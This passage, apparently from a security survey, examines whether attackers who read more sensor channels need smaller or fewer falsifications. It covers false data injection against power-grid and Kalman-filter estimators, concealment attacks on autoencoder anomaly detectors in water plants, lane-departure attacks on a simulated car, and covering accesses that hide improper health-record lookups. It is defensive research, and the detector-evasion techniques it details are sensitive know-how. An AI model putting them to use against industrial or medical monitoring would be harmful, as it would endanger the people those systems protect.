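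Over many attempts, and with enough sensors available, the three attackers alter an average of 4, about 3.5 and about 2.5 channels respectively. Observation can therefore reduce the number of channels altered as well as the size of the perturbation, provided a cap prevents the attacker from putting the whole change into one channel. Without the cap, all three attackers would need to alter only one channel.

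An attacker can only perturb a whole number of channels, so better information about the sensors doesn't always reduce how many it must perturb. In the typical case, a signal with correlation 0.7 lowers the target from 3.645 to about 3.17, which still takes four channels. An experiment that reported only the number of perturbed channels would show no benefit in this case.

### When a hidden channel decides the direction

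In the linear model, the attacker always knows which way to push. That is no longer true if the model multiplies channels together. Take the score

f(x) = x₁x₂,

where the attacker can read and change x₁ but can't see x₂, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The threshold is 1 and x₁ starts at 0. If x₂ is 1, the attacker should raise x₁ to 1, and if x₂ is −1, they should lower it to −1.

An attacker who sees x₂ always succeeds with a change of 1. One who doesn't see it has to guess the direction and succeeds half the time. A larger change doesn't help, since moving x₁ to 10 gives a score of either 10 or −10, depending on x₂. A signal that shows the correct sign 80% of the time raises the success rate to 80%. In this example, observation lets the attacker succeed more often with the same perturbation, as Elnawawy and colleagues claim.

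A medical model might behave this way if one channel changes the meaning of another. A heart rate of 150 could be a warning sign in a resting patient but normal in one who is running. An attacker who wants to trigger a false alarm but doesn't know whether the patient is moving might push the heart rate in the wrong direction.

A detector can also make a larger change useless, which is the plausibility mechanism from the glucose app. In the worked example with one writable sensor, if a detector catches the attack whenever the score ends up more than 1 above the threshold, the attacker has to land the score in a narrow band. A blind attacker does best by aiming for the middle of the likely range, which works about 38% of the time. The rate rises to about 60% with the 0.8 signal and 100% with a full view.

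An attacker can use feedback in place of observation. In the multiplication example, an attacker who learns that the first guess failed can try the other direction. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a more realistic version. In vertical federated learning, several organisations or devices hold different features of the same case, and a server combines them into one prediction. The attacker alters the messages from a few participants and can't see what the others send, but can query the system about the same case a limited number of times and receive a prediction each time. These predictions depend on the true hidden values, so the attacker can use them to work out which changes help.

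Most real models fall between the linear score and the multiplication example. In a neural network, the weights in the formulas become local slopes, which can depend on every channel. The DeepFool algorithm starts from the full current input, computes the slopes there, applies the linear formula and repeats until the output changes. On standard image datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were typically at most about a fifth as large as those of an older one-step method. An attacker who fills in some channels with guesses would compute the slopes at the wrong point. How much this matters depends on how sharply the model's boundary between two outputs bends. Fawzi and colleagues proved that their linear result still holds approximately when the boundary bends only slightly.

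A glucose forecaster is probably closer to the linear case, because a higher recent reading should raise the forecast regardless of what the patient has eaten. If so, seeing meals and insulin would mainly help an attacker make smaller changes. It would raise the success rate less, unless a detector checked the readings against the meals.

### When the writable channel dominates

Observing extra channels helps an attacker little if those channels hardly affect the result. If the unseen part in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the blind attacker would need a change of 4.33 and the informed attacker would need 4.00 on average. The blind attacker's safety allowance would then be about 8% of the change, compared with 45% in the original example.

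In a nonlinear model, one channel can also outweigh the others if its value is extreme enough. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) studies this in vertical federated learning. In its example, a financial technology company and a bank jointly predict a customer's credit score, each from its own records. An "adversarial dominating input" is a set of values from one party that fixes the joint prediction almost regardless of what the other party supplies. Formally, the variance of the output over the other party's possible inputs is at most a small number ε.

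Such inputs provably exist in two common designs, one using logistic regression and the other neural networks. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker needed only 20 samples of the kind of data the other party holds to build inputs that fixed the prediction for at least 95% of that party's test data. The method also worked when the attacker knew only the range of the other party's values. An attacker with this background knowledge would gain little in success rate from seeing the other party's current input.

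In one comparison, however, only about 34% of the attacker's own inputs could be made dominant at the 95% level. An attacker who could see the other party's data might also need a smaller perturbation, because an input designed for one known case may need less change than one that has to work in almost all cases.

### Why an optimal attacker can't lose by seeing more

In all of these examples, the attacker with the better view never did worse. This holds for any model, linear or not. Suppose an attacker who reads the set R follows the best possible rule for choosing a perturbation. A second attacker has the same writable set, budget and knowledge, but reads one more sensor in addition to R. The second attacker can ignore the extra sensor and follow the first attacker's rule, so their best result is at least as good.

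Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the value of a signal as the expected payoff of someone who sees it and then makes the best decision. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the value of reading R is

V(R) = E[ max over permitted d of P(success | x_R, d) ].

The attacker chooses the best d for each set of readings, and the formula averages the result over all possible readings. If R′ contains R, then V(R′) ≥ V(R).

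The general theory goes back to Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an "experiment" is any source of data about an unknown state of the world. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with β are also achievable with α. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever adding random noise to α's result can produce an equivalent of β's. Covering up a sensor is an even simpler way to degrade data. As *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* spells out, it follows that a person who minimises expected loss does at least as well with the more informative experiment.

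The claim that attackers who see more do better is safe only if "more" means the same sensors plus others. The theorem doesn't rank attackers by the number of sensors they read. If one attacker reads five room thermometers and another reads only the insulin dose, neither set contains the other, and in general neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Which set is better then depends on the model and the attacker's aim.

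### What the argument does not promise

The extra sensor may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains an observation by the economists Radner and Stiglitz that when a person has only a few options, a little information often has no value because it doesn't change which option is best. In the multiplication example, suppose the attacker already believes that x₂ is positive with 90% probability. A weak sensor might lower this probability to 80% or raise it to 95%, but the attacker should push up in both cases, so the success rate stays at 90%.

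Whitmeyer also shows that even the first small piece of information has value if it is the most useful a person could get in that amount, but is almost always worthless if it is the least useful. An attacker usually reads whichever device has a flaw, which may not be a useful one.

Sensors also don't contribute equally. In the worked example, suppose the unseen part comes from two independent sensors, each accounting for half the variance. Seeing one of them reduces the average change from 7.29 to 6.33, and seeing the other as well reduces it to 4.02. The second reduction is more than twice as large as the first, although the sensors are otherwise identical. If both sensors always gave the same reading, seeing the first would provide the whole reduction and seeing the second would add nothing.

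Chen and Waggoner call signals substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer and a look at the clouds are substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case of complements. Two people each hold a random bit, and the goal is to predict whether the bits differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer exactly. If the hidden sign in the multiplication example were the product of two unseen sensors of this kind, reading one would leave the attacker at 50%, and reading both would raise that to 100%.

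This makes it harder to decide which sensors to protect from eavesdropping. Chen and Waggoner proved that if signals are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can choose a set within a budget that achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. No efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive share of that value in general, or even when the signals are known to be complements. An analyst who tests sensors one at a time could rate two sensors as harmless when observing both is dangerous, much as manufacturers do when they score flaws separately.

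The argument also assumes that the attacker uses the extra data correctly. Suppose the attacker in the worked example believes the signal has a correlation of 0.8 with the unseen part, but the two are unrelated. The average change is still 5.97, but the success rate drops from 95% to 78%. A blind attacker who always moved the reading by 5.97 would succeed 84% of the time, so this attacker would have done better to ignore the signal.

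Learned systems can make this kind of mistake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trained systems to copy an expert's actions and found that giving them more information could make them perform worse, in both driving and simpler control tasks. The systems could not distinguish observations that caused the expert's actions from those that merely accompanied them.

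*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a learned attacker. In its simulated chase, the attacker controlled the prey and tried to exploit weaknesses in the predators' strategy, without falsifying any sensor. With one version of the training method, the predators caught the prey in 48.9% of rounds when the attacker could see everything and in 40.1% when a quarter of the observations were hidden. Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding a little simplified the input and made learning easier. With several other versions, however, the attacker did slightly or clearly worse with a quarter hidden. An ideal attacker would never gain from losing data, so the improvement in the first case must come from how the system was trained.

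Finally, the argument applies to one decision-maker facing a system that doesn't respond, whereas an opponent may adapt. *Cross-Layer Coordinated Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) models a defender who decides at each step whether to measure a physical system and an attacker who can jam the measurement. A measurement can also help the attacker choose a more damaging input, so the defender sometimes prefers not to take one even if it is free. Extra observations could also hurt an attacker. A defender who knows which channels the attacker reads could feed decoy values into them, and an attacker who trusted those values might do worse than one who didn't read the channels at all.

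## Control-theory results on falsified sensor readings

Power grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so they run a state estimator. This software takes readings from meters around the network and estimates the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each node, by finding the state that best fits the readings. It then calculates what each meter would read in that state. The differences between the actual and calculated readings form the residual, and an alarm goes off if the residual is larger than ordinary noise would explain.

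An attacker has to mislead the estimator without enlarging the residual. Control theorists usually measure an attack's success by the error it can cause at a given risk of detection, rather than by how many readings it changes or by how much.

### An attack that needs no live readings

The simplest model of the readings is

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the hidden state, e is noise and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. (In earlier formulas, x stood for the readings and H for recordings.) The estimator chooses x̂ to make the residual z − Hx̂ as small as possible. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can add Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, and leave the residual unchanged:

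new estimate = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

In a simple example, a water pipe splits into two branches, with a meter on each branch and a third on the main pipe. If the branches carry 30 and 20 litres per second, the meters show 30, 20 and 50. An attacker who adds 5 to the first meter alone produces 35, 20 and 50, which don't add up, and the residual has a size of 2.9. If the attacker also adds 5 to the main meter, the readings are 35, 20 and 55, and the residual is zero. The attacker needs to know that the third reading is the sum of the other two, but doesn't need to know any of the original readings.

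This shows that an attacker does not always need to observe the input. It assumes that the attacker can add to a reading, for example by shifting a meter's calibration. An attacker who instead replaces messages has to read the original value of each falsified channel to send that value plus 5. Reading the other channels would not help either attacker get past this alarm.

Write access matters much more than read access. Liu and colleagues proved that, with m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a suitable perturbation. In the pipe example, any two of the three meters are enough. In a large network, the attacker may need fewer meters than this threshold. In simulations on a benchmark grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

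Live readings would still help an attacker with a more specific aim, such as making the first branch appear to carry exactly 40 litres per second. That attacker must know that the branch now carries 30, just as the attacker of a linear score had to know the margin. Liu and colleagues also describe a variant that enlarges the residual slightly, within the alarm's tolerance for noise. An attacker who could read every meter could better estimate how much of that tolerance the noise had already used.

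### Knowledge, disclosure and disruption

Teixeira and colleagues describe attackers by their knowledge of the system's model, their disclosure resources (the channels they can read) and their disruption resources (the channels they can falsify or block). Several familiar attacks need very different amounts of each.

| Attack | Model knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | none | some channels | none |
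| Denial of service | none | none | blocks data |
| Replay | none | records sensor data | falsifies those sensors |
| Bias injection | limited | none | falsifies some data |
| Covert attack | full | all sensors and control commands | all sensors and control commands |

The power-grid attack is closest to bias injection but requires better knowledge of the model. Teixeira and colleagues observed in 2012 that most research had assumed attackers with extensive knowledge and resources, which left a large part of this space unexplored.

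Their disclosure axis combines live readings with recordings, but recordings can help the power-grid attacker even when live readings don't.

### Learning the model from recordings

Anyone who recorded the three water meters for a while would notice that the third reading always equals the sum of the other two. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) generalized this idea. Without noise, every possible set of readings lies in an n-dimensional subspace, the column space of H. The attacker can estimate this subspace without knowing H by calculating how the recorded readings vary together and taking the n directions in which they vary most. A perturbation that lies within the subspace doesn't change the residual.

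Kim and colleagues proved that recordings from part of the network are enough for an attack when the observed meters meet two conditions. The meters must determine all the state variables that influence them, and they must include a minimal group that the attacker can falsify and without which the operator could no longer determine the full state. The attacker then has one pattern of changes available, which can be scaled to any size.

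Kim and colleagues also used recordings to make up for a lack of write access. When an alarm goes off, the operator's software typically removes the most suspicious reading and estimates the state again. In a "data framing" attack, the false readings make uncompromised meters look faulty. Once the software removes those meters' readings, the false ones fit the model.

An imperfect model makes the attack easier to detect. Suppose the attacker on the water pipe wrongly believes that the main meter registers only 90% of the first branch's flow, and so adds 5 and 4.5 instead of 5 and 5. The residual is then about 0.29, a tenth of the residual from changing one meter alone. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad (2012), in *False Data Injection Attacks with Incomplete Information Against Smart Power Grids*, give the general formula, in which the extra residual grows in proportion to the error in the attacker's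 version of H. They note that operators open and close switches and adjust transformers, so maps and recordings go out of date. An attacker may therefore need current observations to keep the model accurate, even if the attack formula doesn't use them.

However, Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad also proved that an attacker can avoid detection by accurately knowing only a few power lines, if those lines form a cut, meaning that removing them would split the grid in two. The attacker can then shift every state variable on one side by the same amount, whatever the properties of the other lines, but has less choice about which errors to cause.

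### Estimators that follow a system over time

The power-grid estimator treats each moment separately. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for systems that change over time, predicts the next reading from its previous estimate. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the innovation, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of this difference. The alarm usually checks whether recent innovations are too large.

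Noise affects the readings, but in a linear system it doesn't affect how much error the attacker adds. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive equations for this added error, Δe. With one state variable and one sensor that measures it directly, they reduce to

Δe(next) = A × Δe(now) − K × Δz.

A is the factor by which the state carries over to the next step, K is the fraction of the innovation that the filter applies, and Δz is the change the attacker makes to the innovation. Suppose K is 0.5 and changes of up to 1 don't trigger the alarm. The attacker can then add 0.5 to the error at every step. If A is 1, the error grows without limit. If A is 0.6, old errors fade and the total levels off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.25. The equation contains no live readings, so an attacker who knows A and K can plan the whole attack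 in advance.

*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) describes an attacker who uses knowledge of the model and the filter's settings to calculate a constant bias. In a simulation, this bias was hard to detect, while a random bias that caused a similar error kept the alarm's test value above its threshold.

Jovanov and Pajic also show that restricting write access limits the error an attacker can cause. If the system authenticates readings from time to time, so that the attacker can't falsify them at those moments, a stealthy attacker can no longer cause unlimited error, even with knowledge of the full model and the authentication schedule. In three automotive case studies, authenticating less than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

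### What an extra sensor adds

*Consequence Analysis of Innovation-based Integrity Attacks with Side Information* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2017) makes the comparison that the glucose studies lack, between an attacker with a private sensor and one without. Both attackers know the same model and can read and falsify the same sensor's messages to a Kalman filter. The private sensor measures the same state. Each attacker must keep the innovations statistically normal so that the alarm goes off no more often than usual.

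The first attacker's best linear strategy is to reverse the sign of every innovation. When a reading is above the prediction, the filter receives one that is equally far below it. The innovation's size stays the same, so an alarm that checks only size can't detect the change. The second attacker combines readings from both sensors to estimate the true state more accurately, then pushes the filter's estimate away from that state.

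In their numerical example, A is 0.6 and the private sensor has a quarter of the other sensor's noise variance. Their formulas give these long-run errors:

| Attacker | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.51 |
| Reads the transmitted sensor | 1.60 |
| Also reads a private sensor | 1.82 |

The extra sensor increases the error by about 14% with the same write access and stealth. This supports the claim that observation makes attacks more efficient, if we measure efficiency by damage, but it doesn't show that the attacker could make fewer or smaller changes.

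Guo and colleagues also found that the result reverses when A is greater than 1 or less than −1, so that the state tends to grow: the attack with two sensors then does less damage than the attack with one. In the journal version, *Worst-case innovation-based integrity attacks with side information on remote state estimation* (2019), they call it surprising that attacks using the combined information aren't always optimal.

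This is consistent with the rule that an optimal attacker can't do worse by observing more. The two-sensor strategy uses innovations from the attacker's own two-sensor filter, and strategies of this form don't include reversing the original innovation.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Worst-case analysis of innovation-based linear attack on remote state estimation*, study a system with several sensors in which the attacker can listen to every channel but has limited resources for attacking them. This resembles an industrial attacker who taps all of a plant's traffic but can falsify data from only one substation.

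### What memory adds

In *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020) built each false innovation from the latest true innovation and the previous false one. Earlier attacks used only the latest innovation. Both kinds of attacker read the same channel, so any difference in their performance comes from memory rather than an extra sensor. This is a different group from the one behind the power-grid attack.

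The paper uses a number ε to limit how detectable the attack can be. When ε is zero, no detector can do better than guessing, and higher values allow attacks that are easier to detect. For the paper's example, where A = 0.4, the formulas give the following increases in the mean squared prediction error.

| Permitted detectability (ε) | Latest innovation only | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
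| 0.1 | 32% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 51% |

Memory does not help an attacker who must remain perfectly stealthy, because the false innovations must then be independent of one another, as the true ones are. It helps a little if the attacker may leave a statistical trace.

An attacker can also have an information advantage over the victim without reading any extra data. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) contrasts two estimates based on the same corrupted readings, one that accounts for the attack and one that doesn't. The controller uses the second, and the attacker exploits the difference between the two estimates.

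### Choosing when to attack

In recent work, attackers know much less about the model but still see the signal they falsify. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, September 2026) considers an attacker who may change only a fixed share of messages. The attacker doesn't know the system's equations, the alarm or the distribution of the noise, but records normal traffic first and then reads each innovation live. The attacker uses the recordings to tell which innovations are unusually large, and reverses only those.

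We compare this attacker with one who reverses the same number of innovations at random times. For the paper's simulated system with Gaussian noise, the results for random timing come from the formula, and those for selective timing come from the simulations. We express errors as multiples of the normal mean squared error.

| Share of messages changed | Random timing | Largest innovations |
|---|---|---|
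| 2% | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 3.58 | 5.75 |

When the attacker may change only 2% of messages, good timing adds about seven times as much error, so the attack is much more efficient per changed message. The changes are also larger, because reversing a large innovation alters a message more than reversing a small one. According to the formula, the added error is proportional to the total squared size of the changes, so good timing doesn't increase the damage per unit of that total.

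In 2,400 simulated comparisons, an attacker who knew the system's equations chose exactly the same moments to attack as one who did not. This result applies to a single sensor and depends on the network carrying the innovation. If the network carried ordinary readings, the attacker would first have to work out what the filter expected. Ud din and colleagues faced this problem with data from a truck and estimated the innovations from recordings. On simulated data, their method's estimates had a correlation of at least 0.993 with the true innovations.

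Selective timing can also expose the attacker. Reversing the largest innovations left no detectable pattern under Gaussian noise. But when the noise had frequent extreme values, a test for correlation between successive innovations detected the attack every time at the 2% budget, over windows of 5,000 steps. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (October 2026) studies the same scheduling problem when the defender runs such a test.

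### What carries over to learned models

The exact cancellation in the power-grid attack depends on the matrix H, which a learned model does not have. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad (2013) note in *False Data Injection Attacks Against Nonlinear State Estimation in Smart Power Grids* that earlier work established the undetectable attack for linear estimators. If the readings instead follow a nonlinear rule h(x), the attacker has to add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), which generally depends on the current state.

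Suppose one sensor shows x and another shows x². To make x look 1 higher, the attacker must add 1 to the first reading and an amount that depends on x to the second, such as 7 when x is 3 or 11 when x is 5. The attacker therefore needs live observation to keep the two readings perfectly consistent. If x is always positive, observing either sensor is enough, since the attacker can calculate the other value from it.

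A linear attack can still work well on a mildly nonlinear system. Kim and colleagues designed perturbations with a linear model, and these performed well in simulations of nonlinear power grids with 14 and 118 nodes, although the theory no longer guaranteed success.

The results on stealth are harder to transfer to learned detectors. Both the private-sensor and memory comparisons assume Gaussian noise with a known variance, so the distribution of normal innovations is known exactly. A learned detector usually applies a threshold to an error score instead, and the errors may not follow a known distribution. Researchers then have to measure how often each attacker evades the detector, as they have done for water systems.

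The use of recordings applies more easily to learned detectors, because they also rely on relationships between channels. An attacker with enough past data can train a model of those relationships, but might still need live meal and insulin data to make a false glucose reading plausible.

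## Experiments that vary which inputs the attacker can read

Few published experiments compare two attackers who can falsify the same sensors but read different ones. Erba, Taormina and colleagues made this comparison for attacks on water systems in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*.

### Concealing a disturbance in a water system

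The attacker has already disturbed the plant, for example by tampering with its pumps, and wants to avoid detection. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It learned only from normal readings, so it reproduces abnormal ones badly. It raises an alarm when its average error over recent readings passes a threshold.

Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network whose sensors report tank levels, pressures, flows and the status of pumps and a valve. WADI comes from a real testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

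| | BATADAL (simulated) | WADI (real testbed) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 43 | 82 |
| Time between readings | 15 minutes | 1 second |
| Normal operation | 365 days | 14 days |
| Disturbances to conceal | 14 | 15 |
| Detection recall without concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The experiments tested the two industrial attackers introduced earlier, who can change only the sensors connected to a single controller, an industrial computer that runs part of the plant. One reads every sensor in the plant, and the other reads only that controller's sensors. A third attacker can read and change every sensor.

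For the main attack, the attacker needs to know only the detector's general type. The attacker records normal operation, trains a separate autoencoder on the recordings, and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table shows the detector's recall under this attack, where lower recall means better concealment.

| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
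| Reads and changes one controller's sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reads all sensors, changes one controller's | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Reads and changes all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Reading every sensor lowered recall by a further 5 percentage points on the simulated network and 9 points on the testbed. These gains are modest because the attacker who read only one controller's sensors had already achieved about 81% of the full reduction in recall on the simulated network and about 72% on the testbed.

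On the simulated network, write access helped the attacker more than read access did. Among attackers who could read everything, the one who could also change everything lowered recall by another 20 points. On the testbed, the extra write access lowered recall by only another 5 points, less than read access did.

### How solid the gap is

Erba and colleagues also tried a replay attack, which uses recorded sensor readings instead of live ones. On the simulated network, replaying one controller's sensors lowered recall to 0.36. The learned attack with live access to those same sensors lowered it only to 0.39, so an attacker limited to one controller would have done better with the replay. Measured against the replay, the advantage of reading all 43 sensors shrinks from 5 points to 2. On the testbed, replaying one controller's sensors left recall at 0.64, so it did not narrow the 9-point gap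 there.

Replay did much worse with some other sets of sensors. On the simulated network, replaying 20 of the 43 sensors made the attack easier to detect, raising recall from 0.60 to 0.93. The detector had learned how the sensors vary together, and mixing old and current readings broke those relationships. Replaying only one controller's sensors may avoid this problem because they measure the same part of the plant, so their old readings still agree with one another. Replaying all 43 sensors lowered recall to zero.

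The paper concludes that replay raises recall unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. This fits most of the simulated results but not all of the testbed results. Replaying four well-chosen sensors of the testbed's 82 lowered recall to 0.44, although replaying 30 raised it to 0.89.

The attacker who could read everything probably didn't make full use of the extra readings either. In another set of tests on the simulated network, this attacker could change only a set number of sensors, the ones the attack altered most often. Recall was 0.24 with eight writable sensors and 0.38 with 20. An attacker with 20 writable sensors could have left 12 of them alone and matched the result with eight, so the attack method must have caused the worse result. The 14-point difference is almost three times the gap that Erba and colleagues found between the two attackers on this network.

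One likely reason is that the attacker's autoencoder produces a corrected value for every sensor, but the attacker can send only some of them. The corrected values fit a plant that is operating normally, while the sensors that the attacker can't change still show the disturbance. A better method would choose false readings consistent with the other sensors' abnormal values, and reading those sensors could then help the attacker more.

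The comparison also changes more than live read access. The attacker who saw one controller's sensors trained only on recordings from those sensors, and used a smaller autoencoder because the autoencoder's size depended on the number of sensors. An attacker with recordings from the whole plant but live readings from only one controller could have trained a model to estimate the other sensors' readings. The comparison didn't include such an attacker, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from live read access and how much from recordings.

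### Missing error bars

Erba and colleagues report one recall figure per attacker on each dataset, with no error bars. The simulated dataset has only 14 disturbances, so one of average length accounts for about 7% of the abnormal moments, and different results on a single disturbance could produce the whole 5-point gap. The testbed dataset has 15 disturbances, and different results on two of them could produce the 9-point gap.

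Erba and colleagues do give standard deviations for a separate test of how many recordings an attacker needs, in which the attacker could read and change every sensor. They trained the autoencoder on ten random samples of each size. On the simulated network, the standard deviation of recall was 0.02 to 0.03 when the attacker had at least a quarter of the recordings, and 0.09 when the attacker had 5% or 10%. If the one-controller attacks varied by similar amounts, a gap of 0.05 between two single runs could easily be partly due to chance.

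In the same test, cutting the attacker's recordings to 5% raised recall on the simulated network only from 0.14 to an average of 0.22. On the testbed, recall was 0.31 with all the recordings, but the paper gives two figures for 5% of them, or about 16 hours. The main text gives an average of 0.24, while the appendix gives 0.50, which would mean that most of the concealment was lost. The lower figure fits better with the appendix's remark that the attack improved with less data, which Erba and colleagues attribute to the testbed's small size and repetitive layout.

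In a live trial on the testbed, the detector caught four of five disturbances when the attacker didn't conceal them and none when it did. This shows the attack can run fast enough to work in practice. But the attacker could read and change every sensor, so the trial doesn't measure how much reading the sensors helps an attacker.

### The white-box attacker

Erba and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector completely and can repeatedly check how it would score a set of readings. With write access to one controller, this attacker lowered recall to 0.34 on the simulated network and 0.12 on the testbed. They report the same figures whether or not the attacker can read the other sensors, on the grounds that the method doesn't use relationships between sensors.

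But the detector calculates each sensor's error from all the readings, so, as with the glucose model, the attacker's tests are less accurate when it has to guess the unseen channels. The attacker could avoid guessing only by querying a running detector that already receives the true values. These results therefore don't show that a white-box attacker gains nothing from reading the sensors.

They do give a sense of how much an attacker can gain from knowing the detector. On the testbed, when attackers could read everything and change one controller's sensors, the white-box attack lowered recall 24 points further than the learned attack. The learned attack lowered recall 9 points further when it could read the other sensors than when it could not. On the simulated network, with the same write access, recall fell to 0.34 under both attacks, so knowing the detector made no difference.

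### Steering a car out of its lane

Ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, who also studied the timing of attacks, made a similar comparison for a simulated electric car in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Three sensors report the car's heading, how fast the heading is changing and the car's sideways position. The attacker can falsify only the sideways position.

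A neural network chooses the false positions. It learns from recordings of normal driving and has no access to the car's equations, the state estimator or the alarm. In one version of the attack, the network reads all three sensors, and in another it reads only the one the attacker can change. The table gives the results for a single lane change.

| Attack | Peak deviation | Average deviation | Alarm rate |
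|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.2 m | not reported | 0.9% |
| Uses sideways position only | 0.83 m | 0.27 m | 0.4% |
| Uses all three sensors | 2.51 m | 0.77 m | 0.7% |

Reading the two extra sensors let the attacker cause about three times as much deviation. The lane extends 0.9 m on each side of the intended path, so the better-informed attacker forced the car out of the lane, while the other would have left the car just inside it. The extra sensors made a much larger difference here than in the water systems, and the attack triggered no more alarms than normal driving does.

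The extra readings help because all three sensors respond to the same motion. When a false position makes the car steer, its heading changes too, and the state estimator combines both readings. An attacker who sees the true heading can choose a false position that fits it. Ud din and colleagues argue mathematically that a stealthy attack must account for the other channels, or it would disturb the normal correlations between them. In their test, however, an attack that ignored the other channels was still stealthy, staying below the normal alarm rate, but did less damage.

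The attack that used all three sensors set off more alarms than the one that used sideways position alone, so their risk of detection differed slightly. Another version of the three-sensor attack left out a part of the training that makes false readings resemble normal ones. Its alarm rate was 0.4%, the same as for the position-only attack, but its peak deviation was 2.07 m instead of 0.83 m. Using all three sensors therefore still caused a larger deviation at equal alarm rates, although these two attacks were trained differently.

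As in the water study, the less-informed attacker lost access to both recordings and live readings from the other sensors. The results also come from one simulated manoeuvre and have no error bars. Ud din and colleagues give the car's deviation for each version but not the average size of the falsification, so a larger deviation might reflect larger false readings. The results support the claim that observation lets an attacker do more damage at a similar risk of detection, but they don't show that the attacker could cause the same damage with smaller changes.

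Memory mattered even more than the extra sensors. Replacing the network with one that couldn't remember earlier readings raised the alarm rate to 66%. An attacker has to keep track of how far the earlier false readings have moved the car.

They also tested the full attack, which used all three sensors, on five more sophisticated detectors. Two that monitored only the falsified channel caught 0.1% of the attack samples, while three that compared several channels caught 23% to 28%. The paper reports these results only for the full attack, so they don't show how much an attacker gains by reading the other channels when the detector compares them.

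### Hiding an improper look at a hospital record

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, varied how much an attacker could see of the input to a model used to detect improper access to patient records. Hospitals let staff open any patient's record, since a delay could be dangerous in an emergency, and look for improper accesses afterwards. The model examines a week's access log and scores each access by how well it fits the pattern of who usually opens which records.

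The attacker is a staff member who wants to open a record without a legitimate reason. To make this target access look ordinary, the attacker also opens other records. These extra accesses, which Xu and colleagues call covering accesses, serve as the perturbation, and their number is the perturbation count. The attack succeeds only if the model flags neither the target access nor any of the covering accesses.

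Xu and colleagues used a year of access logs from a major hospital, averaging 82,498 accesses per week. They simulated attacks on 100 randomly chosen target accesses in each of 49 weeks. The attacker always knew the model completely and could open any record, but it knew the whole week's log in some simulations and only part of it in others. This design separates the effect of what the attacker can read from the effects of its other resources better than the water and car experiments do.

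The following results are for an attacker who knows the whole log.

| Covering accesses | Target accesses that escape detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 50 | 77% |

An attacker who knew 30% of the log hid about 70% of target accesses from detection with 50 covering accesses. An attacker who knew the whole log needed only 20 to reach the same rate. This fairly directly supports the claim that attackers who see more need fewer perturbations, at least for hiding the target access. The experiment simulated 4,900 attacks, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

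Partial knowledge of the log also makes the covering accesses more likely to be flagged. An attacker who knows the whole log can check each one against the model before making it, and in the simulations none were flagged. These checks are unreliable when the attacker knows only part of the log. Even a small error rate matters when there are many covering accesses. If each of 50 had an independent 98% chance of escaping detection, all 50 would escape only 36% of the time.

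An attack can therefore be detected even when the access to the target is not. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that chose covering accesses by their similarity to the target and to the attacker's usual work. With 50 covering accesses, 96% of target accesses escaped detection, but fewer than 9% of attacks escaped it entirely. With their main method, an attacker who knew 10% of the log almost never did better than one who opened the target record without covering accesses.

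*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarises the effect of partial knowledge as a fall from 77% to 70% for target accesses and from 100% to 25% for covering accesses. The 25% figure needs caution, because in the original paper's discussion of partial knowledge it is the share of target accesses that escape when the attacker makes no covering accesses. The only claim in that discussion about covering accesses is that an attacker with partial knowledge can't guarantee they will all escape.

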